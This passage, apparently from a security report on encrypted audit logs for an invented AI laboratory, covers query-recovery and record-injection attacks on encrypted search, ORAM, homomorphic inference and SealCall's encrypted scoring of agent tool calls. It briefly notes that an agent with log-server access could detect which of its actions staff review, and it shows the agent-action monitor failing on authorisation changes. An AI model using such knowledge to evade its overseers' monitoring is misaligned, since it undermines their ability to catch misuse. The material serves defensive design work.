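Interrupting the attacker's view of searches gives limited protection. The attack by Nie and colleagues links searches across the gaps by their overlaps and identifies the keywords using similar documents and known search frequencies. It recovered about 90% of searches when the attacker could see which records each one returned, and about 50% when the attacker could see only file sizes. An earlier attack recovered about 30% in both cases.

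Chiu (2026) questions these set-ups in *Towards realistic assumptions in searchable symmetric encryption*, a thesis at the University of British Columbia. Chiu finds that documents written by a language model are a poor substitute for real ones because they do not reproduce the keyword frequencies of a specialised field, so an intruder can't simply ask a chatbot to invent a sample of the laboratory's log. Chiu also finds that in real use each search depends partly on the one before, but that these habits change over time, which limits what an attacker can learn from old searches. However, searches for several keywords reveal substantially more when the attacker takes into account which keywords tend to go together. The success rates above are therefore poor predictions for any particular log, and the laboratory's risk could be lower or higher.

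### Records that customers plant

An attacker who can inject records doesn't need a sample of the log, because they write part of it. They can plant one record for each candidate keyword, but Zhang and colleagues found a method that needs far fewer records.

An attacker can identify which of eight candidate keywords was searched for by planting three records. The attacker numbers the keywords from 000 to 111 in binary. The first record contains every keyword whose number has a 1 in the first position, the second every keyword with a 1 in the second position, and the third every keyword with a 1 in the third. If a search returns the first and third planted records but not the second, the keyword is number 101.

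Each planted record halves the number of remaining candidates, because a search either returns it or doesn't. For a list of n keywords, the attacker needs log₂ n records, rounded up, which is 14 for 10,000 keywords. The attacker can use the same 14 records to identify every later search for any keyword on the list.

Each of the 14 records must contain about 5,000 words, or about 35 KB. An e-mail that long would look strange, but customers regularly paste documents of that length into a chatbot. The attacker also needs to see the search results on the log server and recognise the planted records there. Recognising them is easy if the attacker knows when they sent the prompts.

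Limiting the number of indexed keywords per record forces the attacker to plant more records. If the software indexes at most 10 words of each prompt, the attacker can arrange the 10,000 keywords in 100 grids of 10 by 10 and plant one record for each row and each column. Each keyword then appears in exactly two planted records, and that pair identifies it. This takes 2,000 records instead of 14. That is still only 0.004% of a day's log, but a limit on new accounts or a check for strings of unrelated words might stop the attack.

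Limiting the number of keywords indexed per record hardly hinders an attacker with a short list of candidate keywords. The attacker can distinguish 20 keywords by planting five records, none containing more than 10 of them. The limit also means investigators cannot use the index to find the words left out.

Indexing only the fields that the laboratory's own software fills in is more effective. A customer can type "m.ortega" in a prompt, but cannot create a record with the keyword "user:m.ortega", because the software takes that value from the login. Customers do choose which model and tool they use, so they can still plant records that reveal searches for a particular model or tool. To find words in prompts, investigators can decrypt and scan the records instead.

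### What forward privacy stops

The encrypted index described earlier has a weakness when new records are still being added. Once the server has received K₁ in a search for "user:m.ortega", it can calculate the labels of the three existing entries and the label of the next one, F(K₁, 3). It therefore recognises m.ortega's next record as soon as it arrives. An injecting attacker who saved last week's token could also plant 14 records today and run the old token on them.

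Forward privacy means that the server cannot match tokens from earlier searches against records added later. A scheme can provide it by using new keys for a keyword after each search. The laboratory's daily indexes provide it from one day to the next, because each day's tokens come from a different index key, which the server never receives. If staff search each index only after its day has ended, the server never holds a token for an index that is still receiving records. For an urgent search on the same day, a trusted machine can decrypt and scan the records so far.

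Forward privacy does not stop an attacker who plants the records before the search. An attacker who puts the 14 records into Monday's log will be able to identify any keyword on the list that an investigator looks up in Monday's index on Tuesday. Repeating this every day takes very little effort. Haltiwanger and Hoang (2024) note in *Exploiting Update Leakage in Searchable Symmetric Encryption* that Zhang and colleagues considered forward privacy vital against injection, but that Salmani and Barker later adapted the attack to schemes that have it.

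It also does little against attackers who only watch. *Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Forward and Backward Private Searchable Symmetric Encryption* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) concludes that schemes that also have backward privacy, which keeps later searches from revealing deleted records, are about as vulnerable as schemes for data that never changes.

One of their attacks groups the tokens that stand for the same keyword, then compares how often clients use each group with how often people are known to search for each keyword. It recovered only 1.8% of searches when given frequencies for a single period, but between 63.5% and 93.4% when given frequencies for 24 periods, because few keywords rise and fall in popularity at the same times. An outsider would struggle to learn how often the laboratory's investigators search for each keyword, but a colleague who has seen their weekly reports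 might not.

Another of their attacks uses the number and sizes of records added between two searches. It recovered up to 36.8% of searches when the attacker knew half of the added files and the client had deleted up to 30% of the files.

The arrival of new records can also help identify a keyword. Haltiwanger and Hoang count how often clients add or delete entries for it in each period. Adding these counts to an existing attack based on search frequency improved the attack's accuracy by up to 25% for schemes with only forward privacy, and by 5% for schemes that also have the usual levels of backward privacy. In the laboratory's log, a keyword whose entries begin on the day of a product launch probably refers to the new product.

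### What a recovered search gives away

If the keyword is a person's name, the attacker learns who is under investigation. An employee who hears of it can delete files, agree on a story with others or leave before anyone revokes their access. If the keyword is a chemical or a piece of malware, customers who want help with it learn to use a different word. A model running as an agent with access to the log server could detect which of its actions staff are reviewing.

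A recovered search also reveals part of the log. Once the attacker knows that search B was for "payroll", they know that all 40 records it returned contain that word. Each further search they recover reveals more about the same records.

The suspect may not need statistics to identify a search. Suppose m.ortega copied files at 02:14, 02:31 and 03:05, and can see what the log server returns. The laboratory leaves arrival times readable to the minute, so the suspect can narrow down which encrypted records describe the copying. If a search the next morning returns records from only those three minutes, the suspect knows what the investigators are looking at. Average recovery rates do not capture this danger, because they measure how many searches an attacker can identify, not whether those include the search for the attacker's own actions.

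An attacker who recovers 20% of searches may not know which 20%. S-Leak assigns a combination of keywords to every search, even when that combination is wrong. The elimination attack is more useful in this respect because it outputs a keyword only when one candidate remains.

### Hiding which records a search reads

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) moves and re-encrypts records whenever somebody reads one, so that the server cannot tell which record the reader wanted. Path ORAM, which Stefanov and colleagues published in 2013, is among the simplest versions. The server stores the encrypted blocks in a tree, where each node is a bucket that holds up to four blocks. The client, here a trusted machine at the laboratory, assigns every block to a random leaf and keeps a list of the assignments. A block can be in any bucket on the path from the top of the tree to its leaf.

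Suppose the laboratory stores 1,048,576 records (2^20), about half an hour of its log, and pads each to a block of 4 KB. The tree has 2^20 leaves and 21 levels. To read one record:

1. The client looks up the record's leaf in its list, for example leaf 700,113.
2. It reads every bucket on the path to that leaf, which is 21 × 4 = 84 blocks. It decrypts them and finds the record.
3. It assigns the record to a new random leaf.
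4. It encrypts all the blocks again and writes 84 blocks back to the same path. Each record goes as far down as its own assigned leaf allows, and dummy blocks fill the empty places. Records that do not fit wait in a small store on the client.

For both reads and writes, the server sees the client read and rewrite one random path, so it can't tell which occurred. If the investigator asks for the same record again, the client follows a new random path, so the server can't recognise the repetition.

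Reading one 2 KB record this way moves 168 blocks, or 688 KB. The tree has room for about 8.4 million blocks, eight times as many as it holds. The client's list of leaves takes only 2.6 MB. Doubling the number of records adds only one level, so the client would read 27 buckets instead of 21 for a full day's 50 million records.

The logging machines should not act as the client, because the client needs a key that decrypts the outer layer of every block. A separate trusted machine can build the tree after the day ends. The records inside the blocks can stay encrypted under their own keys, so an intruder on that machine could follow the searches but not read the records.

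Both the index and the records have to be in the ORAM. Because the index is small and the records are large, a laboratory might use ORAM only to look up the matches and then fetch the records in the ordinary way. Blackstone and colleagues include this design in their comparison. The server still sees which records the client fetches, so the elimination attack works as before.

### Result sizes

Even with everything in the ORAM, the number of reads gives away the size of a result, since a search with 300 matches takes at least 300 reads and one with three matches takes three. Blackstone and colleagues designed several attacks that use only sizes, which contradicted the common belief that ORAM prevents query recovery. An attacker who sees only the total size of each result must already know about 80% of the data or more to recover many searches, so passive observation alone reveals little.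 If the attacker also sees the size of each matching document, knowing 5% is enough for common keywords. Storing the logs in equal 4 KB blocks hides the size of each document, provided that long records do not show up as a recognisable run of blocks.

Injection can make total sizes much more revealing. Suppose an attacker has seen three searches return 10, 13 and 21 KB, and knows the keywords were "weights", "export" and "payroll" but not which was which. The sizes differ by 3, 8 and 11. The attacker picks the smallest whole number that divides none of these differences, 5, and plants 5 KB of text containing "weights", 10 KB containing "export" and 15 KB containing "payroll". A later search returns 23 KB. Subtracting 5, 10 and 15 leaves 18, 13 and 8, and only 13 matches a size seen earlier, so the search was for "export".

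In tests with 500 keywords, 4 to 16 KB of planted text was enough to recover one keyword. The method always succeeds if nobody else adds documents in the meantime. That can be true of an archive but not of the laboratory's constantly growing log, and the attacker cannot add anything to a daily index once it is closed. For this log, the greater danger is that an attacker plants records before a search so that the server can see them among the results. ORAM prevents this attack by hiding which records the search returned.

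### Padding and false matches

To hide the number of results completely, the laboratory would have to pad every set of results with dummy records to the size of the largest set. Because "model:v7" matches nearly every record, every search would then return nearly the whole log. SEAL, a design from 2020, needs fewer dummies because it only rounds the number of results up to the next power of 2, 3 or 4. With powers of 4, a search with 300 matches and one with 1,000 both return 1,024 records, and there are only 14 possible sizes for anything from one match to 50 million. SEAL also divides the store into sections protected by ORAM, so the server can see which section a search reads but not which record.

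Another defence adds noise to the index. Chen, Lai and colleagues proposed in 2018 to leave out a few true matches at random and add many false ones, so that the results satisfy a form of differential privacy. The server then can't be certain that a returned record contains the keyword, or that an absent one does not. If the index keeps a true match with probability p and adds a false one with probability q, the strength of the guarantee depends on the larger of two ratios:

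e^ε = max( p / q, (1 − q) / (1 − p) )

A smaller ε means better privacy. One setting Su and colleagues tested, p = 0.999 and q = 0.01, gives ratios of about 100 and 990, so ε is 6.9. If a record is missing from the results, the odds that it lacks the keyword may rise by a factor of 990, which is weak protection. Adding more false matches barely helps, because the second ratio depends mainly on how many true matches the index leaves out.

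To bring both ratios down to 10, the index would have to omit 9% of the true matches and return 9% of all unrelated records, about 4.5 million for each day searched. An investigator who misses one matching record in 11 may miss the evidence. Even at p = 0.999, a search with 3,000 matches would lose three on average. Storing each record in several redundant pieces can reduce the losses, but it takes more space and gives the server more to observe. False matches also show investigators records about people they have no reason to look at.

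Neither defence weakened recent attacks much. S-Leak's accuracy fell by less than 10% with false matches and by 5–22% with SEAL's padding. In these tests, the attacker could apply the same defence to their own sample before comparing it with the log. Nie and colleagues' attack still recovered more than 80% of searches in most tests with noise, and more than 40% when the client padded file sizes. Both attacks also use search frequencies, which padding and false matches don't hide.

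### What the defences cost

The following figures are for a search with 300 matches among the 1,048,576 4 KB records. They cover only the transfer of the records. An index inside the ORAM would add reads.

| Method | Data transferred | What the server still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the matches | 1.2 MB | Which records match, how many, and repeated searches |
| Rounding up to 1,024 results | 4.2 MB | Which entries match (dummies included), a rounded number, and repeated searches |
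| 1% false matches | 44 MB | An inexact list of matches, and repeated searches |
| Path ORAM | 206 MB | The number of matches |
| Path ORAM, rounded up to 1,024 | 705 MB | A rounded number of matches |
| Downloading everything | 4.3 GB | That somebody downloaded the records |

At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes at least 0.6 seconds using ORAM with rounding, compared with 3.4 seconds to download all the records. If a search has more than about 6,200 matches, ORAM moves more data than a full download and hides less. ORAM therefore suits rare keywords in a large store, such as one person's account. For common keywords, or searches covering a period of a few hours, the laboratory may as well fetch all the records and search them on a trusted machine.

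The number of matches can also reveal a repeated search. If a search through ORAM returns 2,817 records on Monday and another returns 2,817 on Tuesday, both were probably for the same keyword. Rounding makes equal counts common and therefore less informative. Blackstone and colleagues recommend a scheme that delivers results in batches over several searches, so the server can observe only their combined size. When they took sequences of five searches from a list of only 100 keywords, an average of 385 sequences fitted the same total. The investigator may have to wait for later searches, or send dummy ones, to receive all the results. The scheme still reveals when two searches are for the same keyword.

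Investigators can avoid many repeat searches without special cryptography. Someone who checks on m.ortega every morning can keep the earlier results, encrypted, on a trusted machine and search only the previous day's index, which needs a different token each time. The timing still reveals to the server that somebody searches at nine each morning. To hide this, the software could send a fixed number of searches at fixed times, filling unused places with decoys that have believable keywords and result sizes.

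## Computing on data that stays encrypted

Oblivious RAM hides which records an investigator fetches, but a trusted machine still has to decrypt them to process them. With homomorphic encryption, the server calculates on the ciphertexts and returns an encrypted result, but this takes roughly 10,000 times as long as calculating on plaintext. That delay is acceptable for a short calculation, such as giving a log record a risk score, but not for serving a large language model to customers. The usual way of running a model under encryption also protects only the customer's prompt and leaves the laboratory's weights readable on the server.

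### Adding and multiplying ciphertexts

Most work on encrypted machine learning uses the Cheon-Kim-Kim-Song (CKKS) scheme. It handles real numbers and allows small errors in the results, which neural networks usually tolerate.

In a toy version, the secret key is s = 7 and all arithmetic is modulo q = 1,000,000. To encrypt 0.6, the software multiplies it by a scale of 1,000, adds a small random error, here 2, and masks the result with a random number a = 123,457:

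b = 602 − a × s = 602 − 864,199 = 136,403 (modulo q)

The ciphertext is the pair (136,403, 123,457). The key holder calculates b + a × s, gets 602 and divides by the scale, which gives 0.602. Real CKKS uses polynomials with thousands of coefficients instead of single numbers, and has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt. A polynomial with 65,536 coefficients can hold 32,768 numbers, in positions called slots, and one operation acts on all of them at once.

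To add two encrypted numbers, the server adds their pairs. If 0.8 encrypts to (581,053, 345,678), with an error of −1, the sum is (717,456, 469,135). The errors add too, and the sum decrypts to 1,401, or 1.401 after division by the scale.

Multiplication is harder. The product of the two hidden values is 602 × 799 = 480,998, at a scale of 1,000 × 1,000. The encrypted product also contains a term in s², which the server converts back to the usual form with an evaluation key supplied by the key holder. The server then rescales by dividing everything, including the modulus, by 1,000. The result is 481 at the original scale, but the modulus has shrunk from 1,000,000 to 1,000. Another multiplication would produce a number in the hundreds of thousands, which is too large for the new modulus.

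Bootstrapping restores the room for further multiplications. The server treats the shrunken ciphertext as one with a much larger modulus, where it decrypts to 481 plus an unknown multiple of 1,000. It then removes that multiple, without decrypting anything, by evaluating a polynomial that approximates the remainder on division by 1,000. Bootstrapping uses up much of the room it creates. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a system for encrypted inference on several GPUs, uses settings in which bootstrapping consumes 33 levels of the budget and leaves 18 for the model.

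The key holder should keep exact decrypted values from the server. Anyone who knows that the first pair above decrypts to 602 can subtract 136,403 and solve for s. Returning only a decision, such as "block", reveals far less.

### An encrypted dot product

A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers position by position and adds the results. Suppose four numbers describe a log record and four others describe a known example of misuse. The server has both lists only as ciphertexts. It multiplies them, then rotates the slots and adds:

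| Step | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log record | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Known misuse | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Multiply | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Rotate by two places and add | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Rotate by one place and add | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Both lists have length 1 as vectors, so 0.96 is the cosine of the angle between them, which means the record closely resembles the example. Lists of 256 numbers would need eight rotations. No multiplication depends on the result of another, so the calculation needs no bootstrapping.

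Deciding whether 0.96 exceeds a threshold takes the server much more computation, because CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate. The server has to approximate comparison, division and exponentials with polynomials. The polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 approximates e^x well at x = 0.1, where it gives 1.105, but at x = 5 it gives 18.5 instead of 148.4. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound under which the polynomial degree that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to the width of the input range.

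A few unusually large values inside a language model make every encrypted calculation slower. Developers can reduce them by placing a fixed public text before the prompt and spreading large values over many coordinates. Fan and colleagues credit this combination to Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*.

### Private prompts, readable weights

In the usual design for private inference, the customer generates the keys and keeps the secret one. The customer's computer turns the prompt into numbers, encrypts them and sends them to the server with the evaluation keys, which let the server multiply and rotate the encrypted values but not decrypt them. The server holds the weights in plaintext, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer. It learns the length of the prompt and the number of tokens it generates, but not the text.

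Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude the weights from protection, so an intruder on the server can still copy them from memory. The design also stops the laboratory from seeing what customers do with its model. The laboratory's filters cannot read the prompts, and its audit log would contain ciphertexts that only the customers can decrypt.

Computing on encrypted data is still far too slow for a chatbot. Jayashankar and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on a 128-token prompt. With encryption, one NVIDIA B200 GPU took 241 seconds to produce the first token of the answer, about 12,000 times the 0.02 seconds needed without encryption. Eight B200s took 43 seconds. The encrypted calculation includes 5,890 bootstraps.

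Memory was as great an obstacle as speed. Before the server can multiply a plaintext weight by a ciphertext, it has to encode the weight in a large polynomial, and common layouts repeat each weight many times. The model's weights would have grown from 16 GB to 112 TB. Jayashankar and colleagues found that a regular pattern of repetition remains after encoding, so they could store each distinct value once and reduce the total to 982 GB.

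*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 21.6 seconds for a prompt of the same length on eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation GPUs, using software that automatically divides the work among them. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the invented laboratory's 125-times-larger model would take 45 minutes to produce one token on such a machine.

These figures cover only the first token. Each later token needs another run through the model, which processes only that token and leaves many slots empty. A division takes as many bootstraps for one number as for 32,768. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) therefore move some of these steps to a second encryption scheme that looks up the answer in an encrypted table. They estimate 5.2 to 6.8 minutes per token for Llama 3 8B on one A100 GPU, depending on the length of the text so far. At that speed, a 100-token answer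 would take at least eight and a half hours.

*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) claims less than 100 seconds per token, but *ROSETTA* reimplements the method and estimates 8.2 to 9.8 minutes. Differences in hardware and software may explain part of the gap, so it is safer to compare methods tested in the same setting.

| Task with Llama 3 8B | Hardware | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
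| First token, no encryption | 1 B200 | 0.02 s | Jayashankar and colleagues |
| First token | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s | You and colleagues |
| First token | 8 B200 | 43 s | Jayashankar and colleagues |
| First token | 1 B200 | 241 s | Jayashankar and colleagues |
| Processing a 128-token prompt | 1 H100 | 366 s | Fan and colleagues |
| Each later token | 1 A100 | 5.2–6.8 min | Yu and colleagues |

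Jayashankar and colleagues consider their system unsuitable for most interactive services. They recommend it for work that can wait, such as assessing a patient's genetic risk or looking for vulnerabilities in a company's secret source code. An enclave protects prompts from the host with a few percent of overhead, but its users have to trust the hardware.

### Encrypting the weights as well

The server can also run a model whose weights are encrypted, but the prompt and the weights must then be encrypted with the same key. With the customer's key, the laboratory has to make a new encrypted copy of the weights for every customer, and any customer who obtains their copy can decrypt the model. With the laboratory's key, the laboratory can decrypt every prompt. Using the laboratory's key still makes sense if the laboratory rents computers from a provider it does not trust, because the provider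 can read neither the prompts nor the weights.

Encrypting the weights as well would require considerably more computation than the figures above. In Fan and colleagues' design, only two kinds of matrix multiplication involve two encrypted matrices, both in the model's attention mechanism, where the server compares and combines the prompt's tokens. Each multiplication by a weight matrix involves one plaintext and one ciphertext. If the weights were encrypted, these would also become multiplications of two ciphertexts, each of which produces an extra term that the server has to convert with an evaluation key.

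Encrypting the weights would also eliminate the memory saving, because randomised encryption removes the repetition that Jayashankar and colleagues exploit. With the same layout, the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model would take up at least 224 TB, because a ciphertext consists of two polynomials. A more compact layout would need less memory but more rotations. Jayashankar and colleagues tested only plaintext weights, so a security plan should not use their 43-second timing for a model whose weights are encrypted against theft.

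### Splitting the weights between servers

Multi-party computation is another way to keep the weights hidden from the machines that use them. The laboratory splits each weight into random shares and gives each share to a different server. For example, it can split 37 into 610 and 424, which add up to 37 modulo 997. Either share alone is a random number. Unlike the custodians of a split master key, the servers never combine these shares. They calculate with them and combine only the shares of the answer.

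Adding is easy because each server adds its own shares. To multiply a shared weight w = 37 by a shared input x = 5, the servers need shares of two random numbers prepared in advance, say a = 20 and b = 11, and of their product, 220. They tell each other enough to calculate x − a = −15 and w − b = 26, which reveal nothing about x or w to a server that doesn't know a and b. They can then form shares of

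ab + (x − a)b + (w − b)a + (x − a)(w − b) = 220 − 165 + 520 − 390 = 185,

which is 5 × 37. The arithmetic is much cheaper than with CKKS, but the servers have to exchange messages for each multiplication of shared values. They can send many of these together, although each layer of the model has to wait for the one before.

*PUMA* (2023) reports a time of five minutes for LLaMA-7B. According to Jayashankar and colleagues, BOLT, which combines both techniques, took 91 seconds to process 128 tokens with the much smaller BERT-Base model on a local network. Their own system took 8.8 seconds, but it used eight B200 GPUs.

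The protection depends on the servers not colluding. If the laboratory runs both in the same data centre, an administrator with access to both can add the shares and recover every weight, and so can an intruder who steals that administrator's credentials. The servers need separate owners, staff and software, and at least one owner has to resist bribery and government orders. That may be possible for a small classifier that several organisations use, but a frontier laboratory would have to persuade a second company to run a large part of its computing.

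### Scoring an agent's actions under encryption

Homomorphic encryption is more practical for short calculations. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents SealCall, which lets an outside company judge, without seeing the user's data, whether an AI agent should be allowed to carry out an action. In the paper's example, an office agent may read internal prices but may send a customer only the public quotation. To judge a proposed e-mail, an auditor would normally need the user's instructions, the recipient, the text and its source, all of which may be confidential.

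SealCall divides the work among three domains:

- The agent execution domain runs the agent. Before the agent uses a tool, it supplies the proposed call and the history that led to it.
- The user control domain contains a trusted controller with the secret key. The controller reads everything in plaintext, turns it into a list of numbers, encrypts the list and later decides whether to release the call.
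- The audit service domain holds encrypted examples of unsafe calls. It calculates the dot product of the new call with each example and returns the encrypted results.

The controller decrypts the results and blocks the call if the highest one reaches a threshold. CKKS handles comparisons badly, so the controller does them in plaintext. If the agent changes the recipient after the audit, the controller detects that the call no longer matches the audited one and requires a new audit.

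Luo and colleagues tested the system on 1,252 tool calls from two public collections of agent behaviour, 535 of them unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe calls it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.840. It wrongly blocked 11% of the safe calls. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, scored 0.913 and was about four times faster under encryption in the configuration they timed.

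Even these scores may overstate how well the methods can tell whether a call is permitted. When Luo and colleagues instead set the threshold to block at most 10% of the safe calls in a separate calibration set, SealCall scored 0.812, while a classifier given only the tool names scored 0.846. They conclude that wording and other surface features explain much of the success on this benchmark.

They then built 80 scenarios in which the proposed call and the history stayed the same but the user's authorisation changed. In each scenario, the system had to judge one permitted and one forbidden case, each in two wordings. Neither the system nor the other methods they tried, including logistic regression, got all four right in any scenario. Random guessing would be expected to get all four right in five of the 80. A system that gives nearly the same score before and after the authorisation changes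 fails every time, so it is unreliable for catching an agent that exceeds its permissions.

Encryption did not cause these errors. Luo and colleagues checked 760 records under encryption, and every decision, right or wrong, matched the one made on plaintext. For SealCall's usual format, the final score was off by at most about 0.0000015, which matters only if a score is extremely close to the threshold.

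Scoring an input under encryption took 0.176 seconds on one processor thread, compared with about 19 microseconds in plaintext. Before that, the controller spent about 0.49 seconds preparing the input, mostly computing an embedding of the text. The controller could therefore do the scoring itself almost instantly if it had the examples in plaintext. Outsourcing the scoring is worthwhile only if an outside company maintains better examples and won't share them. However, SealCall doesn't keep the examples secret from the controller, which can work out their numbers from the results of specially chosen queries.

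The trusted controller is the main limit on what the system protects. It has to read the user's data in plaintext and it holds the secret key, so an intruder there gets both. Luo and colleagues also assume that the audit server follows the protocol. A dishonest server could encrypt a low score under the public key and return it for every call, and the controller would release every call. The controller could mix in calls whose scores it already knows, which would expose a server that always cheats, since the server can't tell which calls they are.

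### Scoring an audit log

The invented laboratory could use the same method on its audit log. The logging machine already handles each record in plaintext, so it can compute the list of numbers and encrypt it under the safety team's public key. The laboratory must keep this ciphertext alongside the ordinary one, because the log server cannot do CKKS arithmetic on a record encrypted with AES-GCM. The safety team keeps the secret key on another machine.

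One pass over a day's 50 million records, at 0.176 seconds each, would take about 102 processor-days, so the laboratory would need about 102 processor cores to keep up with its log. Preparing the records at the speed of SealCall's controller would take another 282 processor-days, although GPUs could shorten this considerably. In plaintext, one core could score all the prepared records in about 16 minutes.

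Storage is the harder problem. An encrypted query in SealCall takes up 0.331 MB, so a day's records would need 16.6 TB, or 166 times the size of the log. A ciphertext with these settings has 4,096 slots and each record uses only 256, so packing 16 records into each ciphertext would help. Scoring might then take six to seven processor-days, and the records might need about 1 TB. This saving is untested because Luo and colleagues timed single calls.

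Scoring a smaller set of records is more practical. A single core could score a month's 100,000 flagged records in just under five hours. An outside auditor could, for example, rank these by their similarity to a confidential collection of known attacks. The server processes every record the same way and cannot read the scores, so the computation doesn't reveal to it what the auditor is looking for or which records match. But if the safety team then fetches only the 40 highest-scoring records, the request reveals to the server which ones they are.

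Keyword searches are a poor fit because the server would have to run a comparison on every record, whereas an encrypted index needs one lookup per match. Totals are much easier because they require only addition. Each of the laboratory's 300 machines can encrypt its daily number of flagged records in each category, and the log server can add the 300 ciphertexts without bootstrapping. The safety team decrypts the sum and learns how many weapons flags there were that day, but not which machine or customer they came from. The log server must never give the team the separate ciphertexts, because the same key decrypts those too.

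## How safety staff can investigate encrypted logs

Safety staff can answer many questions about an encrypted log without decrypting it. They can find one account's records or count a known kind of misuse, then decrypt only the few records a second person has approved. Misuse that nobody recognised when the log was written is much harder to find, because a program has to read a large part of the log again. The risk depends on where that program runs and what it can send out.

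### Choosing a method by the question

For the invented laboratory, the usual requests call for different methods:

| Request | Method | What it exposes, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| One account's records | Search capability for the account name | The log server sees which records match |
| A known string in prompts | Scan inside an enclave | The enclave handles everyone's text; the investigator sees matching record numbers |
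| A time range | Readable time field, combined with another search | The log server sees which period interests the investigator |
| Similar behaviour in other words | Language model inside an enclave, or encrypted scoring for a small set | The enclave handles everyone's text; a scoring server sees only ciphertext |
| A count | Labels assigned before encryption, or aggregate summaries | The investigator sees totals, which can identify people when they are small |
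| The full text of a session | Approved decryption | The investigator reads everything in it, relevant or not |

The escrow agent described earlier can issue the capability for an account name. Encrypted scoring, which SealCall uses to judge an agent's actions, is practical for the laboratory's 100,000 flagged records a month but not for the whole log.

Investigators should use a time range only to narrow a search for an account or a string. The laboratory writes about 34,700 records a minute, so ten minutes of the log contain the words of many people who have nothing to do with the case.

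A table of counts can describe a single person. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system suppresses the "high" category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that it contains exactly one conversation. Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person. A safety team that also knows who was in the group could easily link the conversation to a person.

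### Why labels miss new kinds of misuse

Labeling each record before encrypting it is the least resource-intensive way to find misuse. The logging machine already has the plaintext, so a classifier can mark a record "malware" or "fraud", and the laboratory can later count or retrieve the marked records.

A label records only what the classifier could detect when it processed the record. Suppose staff discover in October that some customers get phishing pages by asking the model to "translate a notice from my bank". The classifier could not detect this in March, so it left those records unmarked. A search for "fraud" will not return them, and the improved classifier cannot run on ciphertext. Somebody has to decrypt the March records to find out how long the practice had been going on.

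Classifiers also miss kinds of misuse that they already cover. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged only 31% of a group of conversations about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Other misuse cannot be seen in any single record. In one case the paper describes, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam.

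The laboratory could keep an encrypted embedding of every record and later compare them with new examples. Comparing embeddings in an enclave is much faster than having a language model reread the text. However, at 2 KB each, the embeddings would double the size of the log, and the laboratory would have to delete each one along with its record.

### How Clio groups conversations

Clio is Anthropic's system for finding patterns in unlabelled conversations. A language model summarizes one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. A second model turns the summaries into embeddings, and an algorithm groups similar ones. Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information. Analysts see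 the descriptions but not the conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. They also audited 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions.

Those protections apply to research on how people use Claude. Tamkin and colleagues explain that for safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees can see these results. When a group looks suspicious, designated Trust and Safety staff read the flagged conversations in a secure environment. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on a Clio group.

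An assessor should therefore ask which kind of run a privacy promise covers. Anthropic promises in its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that employees get no access to raw conversations when Clio produces general insights. On another page, it explains that its Trust and Safety team may review any conversation flagged for violating the usage policy. The two statements are compatible, but a customer who reads only one will misunderstand when employees can read conversations.

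Clio is mainly useful for finding repeated behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it will not find a one-off example of extreme misuse. Cost also limits how much a company can reread. They estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. If each conversation takes up ten log records, the laboratory has 5 million conversations a day, and rereading six months of them would cost about $447,000. A random 1% sample would cost under $5,000, but if 20 conversations show a new kind of misuse, the sample has an 82% chance of missing them all.

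In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies on about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question puts conversations in the wrong category, and nobody notices because the conversations can't be read. Safety teams face the same problem. The Anthropic appendix adds that the descriptions sometimes overstate harm, especially when the question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation. A safety team should allow "nothing notable" as an answer and read the original records before acting against anyone.

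### Running the analysis inside an enclave

Clio limits what staff see, but the models that do the reading need plaintext, so an intruder on an ordinary machine running them could read the conversations too. An enclave can close that gap if the laboratory releases the log's keys only to attested code, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe for answering prompts:

1. An analyst writes a search program, a second team reviews it, and the key service adds its hash to the policy for this one job.
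2. The enclave starts the program and attests. The key service releases the keys for the approved days only.
3. The enclave copies those days from the log server in full, so the server cannot tell which records matter.
4. The program decrypts and searches the text in memory. It outputs record numbers and scores, up to a fixed maximum, and no text.

One day of the log has 432,000 interval keys. A hardware module that decrypts 1,000 keys a second would take about seven minutes to release them. The program also needs the private keys of all accounts active that day, because the laboratory encrypts prompts under account keys too. For a few minutes, one machine can therefore decrypt everything customers wrote that day. An attacker who can forge attestation, as the TEE.fail attack allowed, could request the same keys, so the laboratory should run such jobs rarely and only on its listed machines.

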